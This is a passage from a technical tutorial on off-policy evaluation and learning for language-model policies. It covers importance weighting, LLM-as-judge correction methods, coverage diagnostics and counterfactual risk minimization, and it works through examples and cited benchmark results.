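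The researchers tested this on 500 prompts from a public dataset called Nectar, each with seven responses from popular language models. They used the probabilities that Microsoft's Phi-3 gave to those responses as the logging policy, and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3. Set weighting had the lowest error for lists of more than two responses, and plain IPS had the highest at every length. The direct method did well for pairs because each response in most pairs had about an even chance of winning, so predicting 0.5 every time was nearly right and weighting only added noise. In separate simulations, the direct method did worst when the researchers made the reward model unable to fit the true preferences.

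### Why weights explode for long texts

In free text, unlike a choice among seven candidates, the weight is a product over tokens, and its variance can grow exponentially with length. Suppose a text has 200 positions with two possible tokens at each. π0 picks either with equal probability, while π picks one of them 60% of the time. The mean squared weight is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04 for one token, which is harmless, but 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, for the whole text.

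A typical logged text contains 100 of the tokens that π prefers and has a weight of 0.017. A typical text from π contains 120 of them. About 3 in 1,000 logged texts have at least that many, and each of those has a weight of at least 56. An estimate from 1,000 logged texts would therefore depend almost entirely on a few of them. If users didn't care which token appeared, the two policies would have the same value, but the weights would be just as extreme. Even with self-normalization, it would take roughly 2,550 logged ratings to match the precision of one fresh rating.

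The doubly robust method has the same problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the correction nearly vanishes and the estimate relies almost entirely on the uncorrected predictions. The occasional huge weight makes the variance very large.

One alternative is to base the weights on something coarser than the exact text. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* weights each record by the ratio of its rating's probability under π to its probability under π0. This method beat the other estimators in the paper's synthetic comparisons, but an analyst has to estimate the ratio because no sampler reports it.

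### Combining human ratings with a model judge

Running π on stored prompts is cheap, and so is having another language model judge the results. People can then rate a small sample to correct the judge's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the general method. With N outputs that only the judge has scored, and n that people have rated too, the estimate is:

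V_PPI = (1/N) Σ q(ỹⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − q(yᵢ))

Here q is the judge's score, ỹⱼ is an output without a human rating and yᵢ is one with a human rating. The first term is the judge's average score, and the second is its average error on the human-rated sample. The judge's accuracy determines how much the method helps, but even a very inaccurate judge doesn't bias the result as long as it wasn't trained on the ratings used for the correction.

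For example, 200 human ratings of a policy with a value of 0.80 give a standard error of 0.028. Suppose a judge scores another 10,000 outputs, correctly labeling 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the standard error falls to 0.018, about what 500 human ratings would give. If the judge correctly labels 90% of the good outputs and 70% of the bad ones, the standard error falls only to 0.027, so the judge is hardly worth running.

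The basic method assumes that the human-rated and judge-scored outputs come from the same distribution. If the human ratings come from π0's log and the judge scores π's outputs, the second term measures the judge's error on π0's outputs instead of π's. In the running example, if the reward model serves as the judge, its average error on the log is only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, because C is rare there. The estimate is then 0.59 + 0.015 = 0.605, far below 0.80. This formula is the doubly robust one with every weight set to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of distribution shift, but Xiang and colleagues note that such extensions use raw importance weights, which are unstable for long texts.

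Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid these weights by using the judge's error rates instead of its average error. If the judge recognizes a share q₁ of good outputs and q₀ of bad ones, and approves a share p of all outputs, then the true share of good ones is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 approves 62.7% of π0's outputs, which is 8.2 points too many, and 78% of π's, which is 2 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would subtract π0's 8.2 points from π's 78% and give about 0.70, while this formula gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.80. The formula's correction can be noisier, and it works across policies only if the judge recognizes good and bad outputs at the same rates for both. A new policy that writes more persuasive wrong answers would break that assumption.

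### Matching outputs by meaning

OTROPE (optimal transport-based robust off-policy evaluation) keeps the structure of prediction-powered inference but gives more weight to human-rated outputs that resemble what π produces. It doesn't need token probabilities, so it can compare models available only through interfaces that don't return those probabilities.

The method has four steps:

1. People rate n outputs from π0, and a judge scores both these and N unrated outputs from π.
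2. An *embedding* model converts each prompt and output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together.
3. An algorithm chooses non-negative weights for the rated outputs, adding up to 1, that make the weighted collection match π's outputs as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by *optimal transport*, which is the least total distance needed to move one collection onto the other.
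4. The weights then correct the judge's average score:

V_OTROPE = (1/N) Σ q(ỹⱼ) + Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − q(yᵢ))

Because the weights in step 3 can be chosen freely, the exact solution assigns each unrated output's 1/N share of weight to the nearest rated output. In practice, the researchers solve a smoothed version that spreads each share over several neighbours. No weight can exceed 1, so a single chance match can't inflate the estimate as it can in IPS.

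Xiang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated numbers, with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated samples. When the two distributions differed moderately, its average error was 0.24, compared with 0.91 for IPS, 0.96 for the doubly robust method and 2.03 for prediction-powered inference. With twice the shift, the errors were 1.04, 6.91, 6.42 and 4.01, in the same order. But these simulations favoured OTROPE, because the researchers gave it an embedding made of exactly the two quantities that determined the rating, whereas a real embedding model is built without that information.

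They then used human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They defined a policy's value as its win rate against a pool of other models. For Chatbot Arena, the rated outputs came from Koala-13B, a much weaker model than either target policy. Five small language models acted as judges, and a trained network combined their verdicts. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated win rate over ten runs.

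| Target policy (true win rate) | IPS | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0.755) | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.607) | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.010 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.843) | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.103 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers (0.870) | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every row. It also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model used as the only judge, which had errors from 0.153 to 0.228. The comparison with IPS and the doubly robust method is less informative because token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier. Those methods might be more competitive with recorded propensities and short outputs.

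OTROPE also replaces the assumption about token probabilities with two assumptions about the embedding. One is that the rated outputs cover every region where π's outputs fall. On Chatbot Arena, π's outputs were about as close to the nearest rated output as to each other. On RewardBench 2, they were nearly six times as far away, which is consistent with the larger errors there.

The judge's error must also be similar for outputs with similar embeddings. This can fail when a small change in wording matters a great deal. For example, a correct proof and an incorrect one that differ by a single minus sign may have almost the same embedding. If the judge approves both and only the correct proof is rated, the judge's error on the incorrect one goes uncorrected.

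If both assumptions hold, the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. One term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of human ratings and d is the effective number of dimensions along which the embedded outputs vary. The researchers estimate d at 24 to 29 for their data. At d = 24, halving that term would take about 17 million times as many ratings. The actual error may fall much faster, but the bound guarantees little accuracy for a sample of 1,600.

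The results also depend on how much detail the embedding keeps. Compressing the embeddings to 64 numbers per comparison instead of 128 raised the error for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.010 to 0.076, only slightly below the 0.080 of prediction-powered inference. For GPT-4, the error stayed at 0.049 with the trained combination of judges but rose from 0.029 to 0.088 with a majority vote. Replacing the embedding model with simple word counts hurt accuracy less, though the doubly robust method then beat OTROPE in one of four comparisons.

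## Checking whether the logged outputs cover the new policy's

Before trusting a weighted estimate, an analyst has to check two conditions. *Full support* means that π0 could have produced every output that π can. *Adequate overlap* means that no output of π is so rare under π0 that its weight dominates the estimate.

A log can have full support without adequate overlap. Suppose π0 produced C once in 2,000 answers instead of once in 20. The IPS estimate of π's value would still average 0.80 over repeated logs, but C's weight would be 1,400. About 61% of logs with 1,000 ratings would contain no C and give an estimate near 0.17. A single thumbs-up for C would raise the estimate to about 1.6.

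A language model that samples without truncation has full support, so overlap is usually the harder condition to meet. Overlap can fail even with a short list of options if the policy chooses repeatedly. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. The weights for these decisions multiply over a patient's stay, as token weights do over a long text. If each of 18 decisions had a mean squared weight of 1.3, the mean squared weight for the stay would be about 112, and the records of 500 patients would have an effective sample size of about four. This problem is one reason Pei, Bo and colleagues didn't train the language model directly on patient outcomes.

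### Measures of overlap

The simplest measure is the largest weight in the log, which shows whether one rating could decide the result. The mean squared weight takes every output into account. If π0 has full support, it equals 1 plus the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of the distance between two distributions:

(average of w² under π0) = Σ π(y)² / π0(y) = 1 + χ²(π‖π0)

The *effective sample size* (ESS) converts this into a number of ratings:

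ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. For π, the mean squared weight is 9.97, so 1,000 logged ratings have an ESS of about 100. This is only a rough guide, because the formula ignores the ratings themselves. In this example, the self-normalized estimate was as precise as an estimate from 155 fresh ratings, because ratings of C, which carry most of the weight, vary less than average.

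Developers often instead track the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the weight over π's outputs. This average can be small even when a few weights are very large. If every output of π had a weight of 2.7, the KL divergence would be 1 and 1,000 ratings would be worth about 370. The KL divergence would also be 1 if nine-tenths of π's outputs had a weight of 0.9 and the remaining tenth had weights near 57,000, but π0 would then produce an output from that tenth only about once in 570,000 answers.

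Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that distinguishes these cases. Their *coverage profile* gives, for each value of N, the share of the target's outputs whose weight is at least N. At N = 1,000, it is zero in the case with equal weights and one-tenth in the other. In their graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence between the data and a model fell steadily during training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

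The case with the rare tenth also shows that ESS can be high even when the log is missing outputs the new policy would produce. A log of 1,000 ratings would almost certainly contain none of the rare outputs, so every weight would be 0.9 and the ESS would be 1,000, the maximum. The only warning would be that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1.

### When an output is missing

A second target policy, π₂, produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Its true value is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.66. But D never appears in the log, so a fifth of π₂'s outputs have no ratings.

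| Measure, from an average log of 1,000 ratings | π | π₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 14 | 10 |
| Mean squared weight | 9.97 | 5.17 |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 124 |
| Mean weight | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The first three measures are computed only from logged outputs, so they make the log look better suited to π₂ than to π. Even a policy that produced D half the time and otherwise behaved like π0 would have a weight of 0.5 on every logged output and an ESS of 1,000.

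Plain IPS tends to 0.62 for π₂ because it leaves D out of the sum. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this bias equals minus the reward the target policy would earn from unsupported outputs, a reward of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 here. Omitting an output is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero, so the bias depends on the rating scale. If an analyst recorded thumbs-down as −1 and thumbs-up as 0, a missing output would count as a perfect one, and the same log would give an estimate equivalent to 0.82 on the original scale.

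The self-normalized estimate doesn't depend on the scale, but it tends to 0.62 / 0.8 = 0.775, which is further from the true value. This amounts to assuming that D is as good as the average of π₂'s other outputs. For this prompt, 0.775 is the value of a policy that behaves like π₂ but never produces D.

The mean weight of 0.8 shows that the logged outputs don't fully cover the new policy's. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected mean weight and the target policy's probability of producing unsupported outputs, which they call the *support divergence*, add up to 1. This check needs no ratings, so the analyst can include unrated outputs. With 1,000 outputs, the mean weight's standard error for π₂ is 0.067, so a shortfall of 0.2 would usually be noticeable, but with 100 outputs it could easily be due to chance.

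Sachdeva and colleagues also give a guarantee for this check, but it is loose. Their formula gives about 295,000 as the number of logged outputs needed to estimate the missing share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, although about 7,000 would be enough in this example. This number grows with the inverse square of the smallest propensity, so the guarantee is useless for paragraphs of text. The mean weight is also unreliable for long texts. In the earlier 200-token example, typical weights were 0.017 even though π0 had full support, so a low average could reflect poor overlap instead of missing support. An analyst who can still run both models can do better by sampling from π and calculating how likely each output was under π0.

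### What more data cannot settle

Without further assumptions, no number of ratings of π0's outputs can reveal D's reward. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that such gaps in coverage are common in practice, since many systems always make the same choice in a given situation.

The gap also affects the choice between policies. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, for any set of candidates that includes π0, there are possible rewards for which choosing the policy with the highest IPS estimate can lose as much value as the full range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence among the candidates, even with unlimited data. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy produces unsupported outputs 60% of the time and each has a reward of −1, IPS leaves out −0.6 and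 estimates the policy's value at −0.1, so the two policies look equally good.

Analysts can still bound the value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split it into the part from supported outputs, which the log can determine, and the part from unsupported ones. If every reward lies between a known minimum and maximum, then

V_supported + m × r_min ≤ V(π) ≤ V_supported + m × r_max

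where m is the missing share. For π₂ the bounds are 0.62 and 0.62 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.82. Even this wide range is useful. Given enough data to estimate the 0.62 precisely, it shows that π₂ is better than π0, whose value is 0.545. It can't show whether π₂ is better than π, whose value of 0.80 falls inside the range. With only 1,000 ratings, the 0.62 has a standard error of 0.065, so the comparison with π0 would also be uncertain.

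Khan and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming that an action's average reward changes gradually between similar contexts. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between contexts and sets a limit, L, on how much the average reward can change per unit of distance. Suppose π₀ did produce D for another prompt at a distance of 0.2, where it earned a thumbs-up 30% of the time. With L = 1, D's chance of a thumbs-up for the original prompt must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and π₂'s value between 0.64 and 0.72. With L = 0.25, the range for π₂'s value shrinks to 0.67 to 0.69, which excludes the true value of 0.66.

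The data can show that some values of L are too small, because rewards for logged outputs change faster than those values allow, but can't confirm that a value is large enough for outputs nobody rated. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the bounds for several values, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. In their two partly simulated examples, the smoothness assumption gave valid bounds that were narrower than those from the reward range alone.

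### Three remedies for missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of learning a policy from a log with missing support.

**Restricting outputs.** The new policy gives zero probability to any output π0 could not have produced and rescales the rest. This turns π₂ into a policy with probabilities 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 and 0, whose value IPS can estimate without bias. But the restricted policy can never use a good output that π0 excluded, even one that did well for similar prompts. Running it also requires checking each time which outputs the logging policy could have produced. After several rounds of training on data from earlier policies, this check would have to include all of them. When the goal is evaluation, the restriction changes which policy's value is estimated, as *DOLCE* (2025) notes about methods that alter the target policy to fit the log.

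**Extrapolating rewards.** The analyst fills in a reward for each unsupported output, using either the lowest possible reward or a reward model's prediction. The lowest reward is the cautious choice, and it discourages the policy from choosing such outputs without forbidding them. The doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction automatically, because it has no logged errors to correct the prediction for an unsupported output. The earlier reward model predicted 0.6 for D, which would give π₂ an estimate of 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.74. The remaining bias is the model's error on D multiplied by D's probability, or 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the log contains no data that would reveal it.

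The learner can restrict itself to policies that produce unsupported outputs at most a fraction κ of the time. With κ = 0.1, it would reject π₂. The learner can enforce this limit through the mean weight, using only the recorded propensities. In practice, it adds a constant k to every reward, which raises a policy's IPS estimate by k times its mean weight. A policy with unsupported outputs therefore gains less than one without. Some bias remains, and someone has to choose κ or k.

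The researchers tested these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, and on credit-card data converted into a choice among eight actions. They trained a neural network as the logging policy and removed any action it gave a probability below 0.01. Making the network's choices more concentrated increased the share of unsupported actions.

Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, and it did especially badly when the researchers shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Restricting outputs also did poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. It also benefited least from more data. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets. On the credit-card data, policy restriction earned an average reward of 0.793 with full support and 0.759 when 80% of actions lacked support, compared with 0.71 for the logging policy.

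The researchers then made the reward model worse by training it on fewer input features. The doubly robust method and the other methods that relied on the model lost much of their accuracy. Policy restriction was unaffected because it doesn't use a reward model, which is why they recommend it.

These experiments had at most ten actions, and no supported action had a probability below 0.01. For free text, nobody can list the unsupported outputs, and the mean weight is too noisy to enforce a limit. Developers can instead keep a new policy close to one with known behaviour. Pei and colleagues do this by sampling a few treatments from a model trained to imitate clinicians and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Taking fewer samples keeps the policy closer to the clinicians' choices. But the researchers caution that this doesn't guarantee enough records for every treatment the policy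 selects. Developers can also collect new ratings where the log has none. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) studies how to combine new ratings with the old ones.

### A test on open-ended text

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether weighting works for ordinary chatbot answers. They took 5,000 English prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could calculate all the probabilities they needed. Five policies answered every prompt:

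- **Base**, the logging policy, was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction.
- **Clone** was the same model with the same instruction and a different random seed.
- **Premium** was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- **Parallel universe** was the 70B model with an instruction to imagine several answers and give the one that would help the user most.
- **Unhelpful** had an instruction to confuse and mislead the user.

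OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much, served as the judge. The researchers used a sample of GPT-5 scores for the base policy's answers to learn how to convert the judge's scores into GPT-5's. They then compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, using different numbers of prompts and GPT-5 scores.

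The raw weights were uneven. For the premium policy they ranged over about 130 orders of magnitude, and for every policy except clone the effective sample size (ESS) was below 1% of the sample. The researchers therefore *stabilized* the weights by fitting rising and falling curves that related them to the judge's scores, blending the curves with a constant, and replacing each weight with the resulting value. This raised the ESS above 80% for every policy.

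Stabilizing the weights did not make the rankings useful. The main test was how often an estimator put two policies in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. The self-normalized estimate with raw weights did so 38% of the time, and IPS with stabilized weights 47%. The best direct method, which averaged converted judge scores over each policy's own answers and accounted for answer length, reached 94.4%. A doubly robust version with stabilized weights reached 94.1%, so adding the weighted log to the fresh answers did not improve the rankings.

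Evening out the weights can raise the ESS without adding answers to the log. In the four-output example, an analyst could set every weight to 1 and get an ESS of 1,000, but the estimate for any policy would then be π0's value of 0.545. Something similar may have happened here. With the unhelpful policy excluded, stabilized IPS had an average error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the direct method. That would be expected if the remaining policies were similar in quality and the estimator gave each one roughly the base policy's score. Its errors would then be small, but it couldn't rank the policies.

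### Target-typicality coverage

To explain the failure, Landesberg and Narayan measure how often the logging policy writes the kind of text that the target policy would. Their *target-typicality coverage* (TTC) takes three steps:

1. For each of the target policy's own answers, calculate its average surprisal per token under the target policy. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so predictable text has a low average.
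2. Find the level that 90% of these answers fall at or below. Texts at or below it form the target-typical region.
3. Calculate the same average for the logged answers, again under the target policy. TTC is the share of them that fall in the region.

They then prove a lower limit on the standard error of an IPS estimate:

SE ≥ σ × (α / √(βn)) × √(1 + χ²)

Here α is the target policy's probability of producing an output in the region, which is 0.9 by construction, and β is the same probability for the logging policy, which TTC estimates. Within the region, σ is the smallest standard deviation of the ratings for any output, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their outputs. In the running example, the region for π contains B and C, so β is 0.30 and the limit is 0.030. The self-normalized estimate's standard error is 0.032, which is already close to that limit.

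The table gives the results for the four target policies. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how much poor coverage multiplies the standard error.

| Policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilized | TTC | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

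Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on weighted logs when TTC is below 0.70. Only the clone policy meets this threshold. They also recommend an effective sample size (ESS) of at least 30%, but stabilizing the weights can raise ESS to that level without improving coverage.

TTC is 0.30 for both π and π₂ in the running example, so it doesn't detect that D is missing. Low TTC also accounts for only part of the multipliers. Of the three policies that fail, Parallel universe has both the highest TTC and the largest multiplier. According to the formula, low coverage contributes at most a factor of about two for any of these policies, so most of the increase must come from differences within the region.

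The proof of the limit uses the true weights. Stabilized weights can give an estimate with a smaller standard error, but that estimate is unbiased only if the judge's score captures everything about an answer that affects both its weight and its quality. The limit therefore doesn't fully explain why stabilized IPS ranked the policies so badly.

### Unreliable probabilities

Clone and base are the same policy, so every weight should be 1 and the ESS should be 100%, but it was 26%. The researchers had obtained the probabilities by sending finished answers back to a hosting service, and they suspect that rounding differences and inconsistent software changed the values. Clone's TTC was also too low, at 79.6% instead of the 90% set by the region's definition.

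Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of bad probabilities from that of poor coverage. Their best evidence that coverage matters on its own is a simulation with exact weights. For medium and large differences between the policies, TTC fell from above 0.8 for 25-token sequences to below 0.01 for 400-token ones, and the error of IPS grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01 at every length. When the policies differed only slightly, the error of IPS stayed much closer to the direct method's. Weighting may therefore still be practical for small policy changes or short outputs.

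### Auditing the judge on each policy

The direct method avoids the overlap problem by generating new answers, but it still uses the base policy's answers to learn how to convert the judge's scores into trusted ratings, so the conversion may be wrong for other policies. Landesberg and Narayan check this with a *residual audit*. They collect trusted ratings for a small sample of each policy's answers, subtract the converted judge scores, and test whether the average difference is zero. They recommend 50 to 200 ratings per policy.

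The clone, premium and parallel universe policies passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed with an average difference of −0.31, meaning the converted scores greatly overrated its misleading answers. When a policy fails, the researchers' rule is to withhold its estimated value or learn a new conversion from its own answers. A policy can pass and still have large errors for some kinds of prompt if overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

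The conversion is also sensitive to the mix of answers used to learn it. A separate test on human preferences compared it with the error-rate formula from Lee and colleagues. The conversion was more accurate when the training and test samples had the same share of positive labels. But when positive labels made up 30% or 70% of the training sample and about 51% of the test sample, the conversion was off by 0.14, while the formula's average bias stayed below 0.007. A log from a much weaker or stronger policy could create this mismatch.

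The main benchmark measures agreement with GPT-5, which may differ from what people would prefer. The judge came from the same company as GPT-5 and received the same instructions, so the two models may share biases that make the conversion look more accurate than it would against human ratings. A smaller experiment on programming problems avoided this by using automatic tests as the standard instead. In that experiment, the audit flagged a deliberately bad policy and also GPT-4o mini when it judged its own code.

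The 0.70 threshold has weaker support. The researchers set it for samples of about 5,000 prompts and differences in value of about 0.02, so other uses would need a different number. Their benchmark also contains no policy with a TTC between 49.4% and 79.6%, and the only one above the threshold is a copy of the logging policy, π0. So the results don't show how much coverage a policy that differs from π0 would need before weighting could rank it correctly.

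## Learning a policy by counterfactual risk minimization

Anyone who can estimate one policy's value from a log can also search for the policy with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, this search tends to find a policy whose estimate is high by luck, because estimates vary most for policies far from π0.

For example, suppose π0 produces one good output 80% of the time, and 60% of users like it. It also produces each of 20 poor outputs 1% of the time, and 30% of users like those. In a log of 100 ratings, if a poor output gets even one thumbs-up, the policy that always produces it has an IPS estimate of at least 1. The chance that at least one poor output gets a thumbs-up is 99.8%, so the search will almost always select a policy with a true value of 0.3 over one with a true value of 0.6.

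### Penalizing uncertain estimates

Swaminathan and Joachims choose the policy with the best guarantee instead of the best estimate. They use losses between −1 and 0, where lower is better. If the reward is minus the loss, their upper bound on loss becomes a lower bound on value:

V(π) ≥ V_clip(π) − √(18Qs²/n) − 15MQ/(n − 1)

Here s² is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards, uᵢ = min(wᵢ, M) rᵢ. Q is log(10N/γ), where N counts the policies that differ noticeably on a sample of this size, and γ is the chance that the bound fails. The derivation has three steps:

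1. Because clipping never raises the average estimate when rewards are non-negative, a lower bound on the clipped value is also a lower bound on the true value.
2. For a single policy, an empirical Bernstein inequality limits the gap between the sample average and the true average. This limit depends on the variance in the sample, so it is tighter for policies close to π0.
3. The search considers many policies, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. The log N inside Q accounts for this.

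The last term is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. The factor √(18Q) is also the same for every policy, so Swaminathan and Joachims replace it with an adjustable number, λ. The result is *counterfactual risk minimization* (CRM), which chooses the policy that maximizes

V_clip(π) − λ√(s²/n).

The square root is the estimate's standard error. The bound justifies the form of this penalty better than its size. With three candidate policies, γ = 0.05 and M = 20, the bound subtracts about 10.7 standard errors. With 1,000 ratings, the last term subtracts a further 1.9 units of reward, more than the range of possible rewards. In practice, the analyst chooses λ using held-out log data.

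The table applies the penalty to three policies from the running example: always A, always B and always C. Each score is the average estimate minus λ standard errors, without clipping.

| Policy | True value | Standard error, 100 ratings | Score, λ = 2, 100 ratings | Score, λ = 1, 100 ratings | Score, λ = 2, 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
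| Always C | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

With 100 ratings, A scores highest under a penalty of two standard errors (λ = 2), and C scores highest under a penalty of one (λ = 1). With 1,000 ratings, C scores highest even under the larger penalty. Always choosing A is worth less than following π0, so an analyst should include π0 among the candidates. With 100 ratings, π0 would score 0.45 with λ = 2 and 0.50 with λ = 1, the highest score in both cases.

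### How POEM works

Swaminathan and Joachims turned the principle into an algorithm called POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models). It learns policies of the form

π(y | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

where φ(x, y) is a list of features describing the input and output together, θ is a list of learned parameters, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The small-batch version works as follows:

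1. Rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and hold back a quarter of the log for validation.
2. Set the cap M to the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the logged propensities, and choose several values of λ to try.
3. Start with θ = 0, which makes every output equally likely.
4. Replace the standard deviation with an upper bound that is a sum over records. The standard deviation depends on all the records together, so its gradient can't be computed from a small batch. The bound touches the true value at the current θ.
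5. Go through the log in batches of 100, adjusting θ to increase the weighted reward minus the penalty.
6. Recalculate the bound after each pass, and repeat until the results stop improving.
7. Use the held-back records to choose among the policies trained with different values of λ.

The bound in step 4 multiplies each record's gradient by approximately 1 − (λ/√n)(uᵢ − ū)/s, where ū and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted rewards at the start of the pass. This reduces the influence of records with unusually large weighted rewards, so one lucky rating is less likely to determine the policy.

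Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. They trained π0 on 5% of the labelled data and used it to label the training items four times. The learner received the number of wrong labels each time, but not which ones were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item over ten runs, using the versions of IPS and POEM that process the whole log at every update.

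| Dataset | Possible labels | π0 | Clipped IPS | POEM | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM was significantly better than IPS on every dataset, but the difference was large only on TMC. Most of the improvement over π0 came from weighting the logged data rather than from the variance penalty. The penalty mattered more in the small-batch versions. On Scene, for example, IPS averaged 1.519 wrong labels and POEM averaged 1.143.

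Another experiment made π0 less random. POEM still outperformed π0 while some randomness remained, but when π0 almost always made the same choice, POEM did no better than taking π0's most likely answer each time.

### Avoiding or memorizing the log

CRM can fail badly if the rewards are on the wrong scale. Suppose an analyst records a thumbs-down as a loss of 1 and a thumbs-up as a loss of 0. Outputs missing from the log then count as perfect, so a policy that always answers with D has an estimated loss of zero, even though D's true loss is 0.8. The variance is also zero, so the penalty has no effect. Swaminathan and Joachims avoid this by requiring losses between −1 and 0, which makes the policy's estimate of zero the worst possible score.

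That scale has the opposite weakness. Suppose a log contains one answer to each of many prompts, and every prompt has the same four outputs and probabilities as the running example. A policy could memorize the log and repeat each logged answer. Its weights would be 1/0.7 for A, 1/0.25 for B and 1/0.05 for C, and would average 3 instead of 1. The IPS estimate would be 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.0, but the share of thumbs-up can't exceed 1. The policy's true value on those prompts would be about 0.545, because the memorized answers are a sample from π0.

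Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, describe *propensity overfitting*, in which the learner improves its score by changing the total weight of the logged outputs, whatever their ratings. If rewards are positive, it favours policies that reproduce the log, and if they are negative, it favours policies that avoid the log. A mean weight far from 1 is a warning sign of propensity overfitting.

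Their remedy is to train on the self-normalized estimate, which divides by the total weight. For the memorizing policy, this gives 2.0 / 3 = 0.67. The resulting algorithm, Norm-POEM, made fewer errors than POEM on all four datasets. On Yeast, it averaged 3.876 wrong labels and POEM averaged 4.520. When the researchers recorded losses as positive numbers on TMC, POEM's mean weight fell to 0.000 and it got 17.3 of 22 labels wrong, worse than random guessing. Norm-POEM averaged about 2.1 wrong labels with either way of recording losses.

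Dividing by the total weight doesn't prevent ordinary overfitting. A policy that repeated every liked answer and avoided every disliked one would have a self-normalized estimate of 1.0, however it behaved elsewhere. Norm-POEM therefore keeps the variance penalty. Without it, the average number of wrong labels on TMC rose from 2.072 to 3.609, slightly worse than π0's average.

*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the self-normalized estimate can also reward a policy for leaving π0's support, because lower total weight means a smaller denominator. In the running example, a policy that produced C 10% of the time and D 90% of the time would have a self-normalized estimate of 0.9, the same as always producing C, but a true value of 0.27.

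### Training a neural network on the log

Neural networks usually learn from small batches, but no small batch gives an unbiased gradient for the self-normalized estimate, because the denominator depends on the whole log. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, get around this with a method called BanditNet. If the best policy's mean weight were known to be S, the learner could maximize the IPS estimate among policies with that mean weight. The standard method for such constraints, a Lagrange multiplier, amounts to subtracting a constant b from every reward:

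maximize (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − b)

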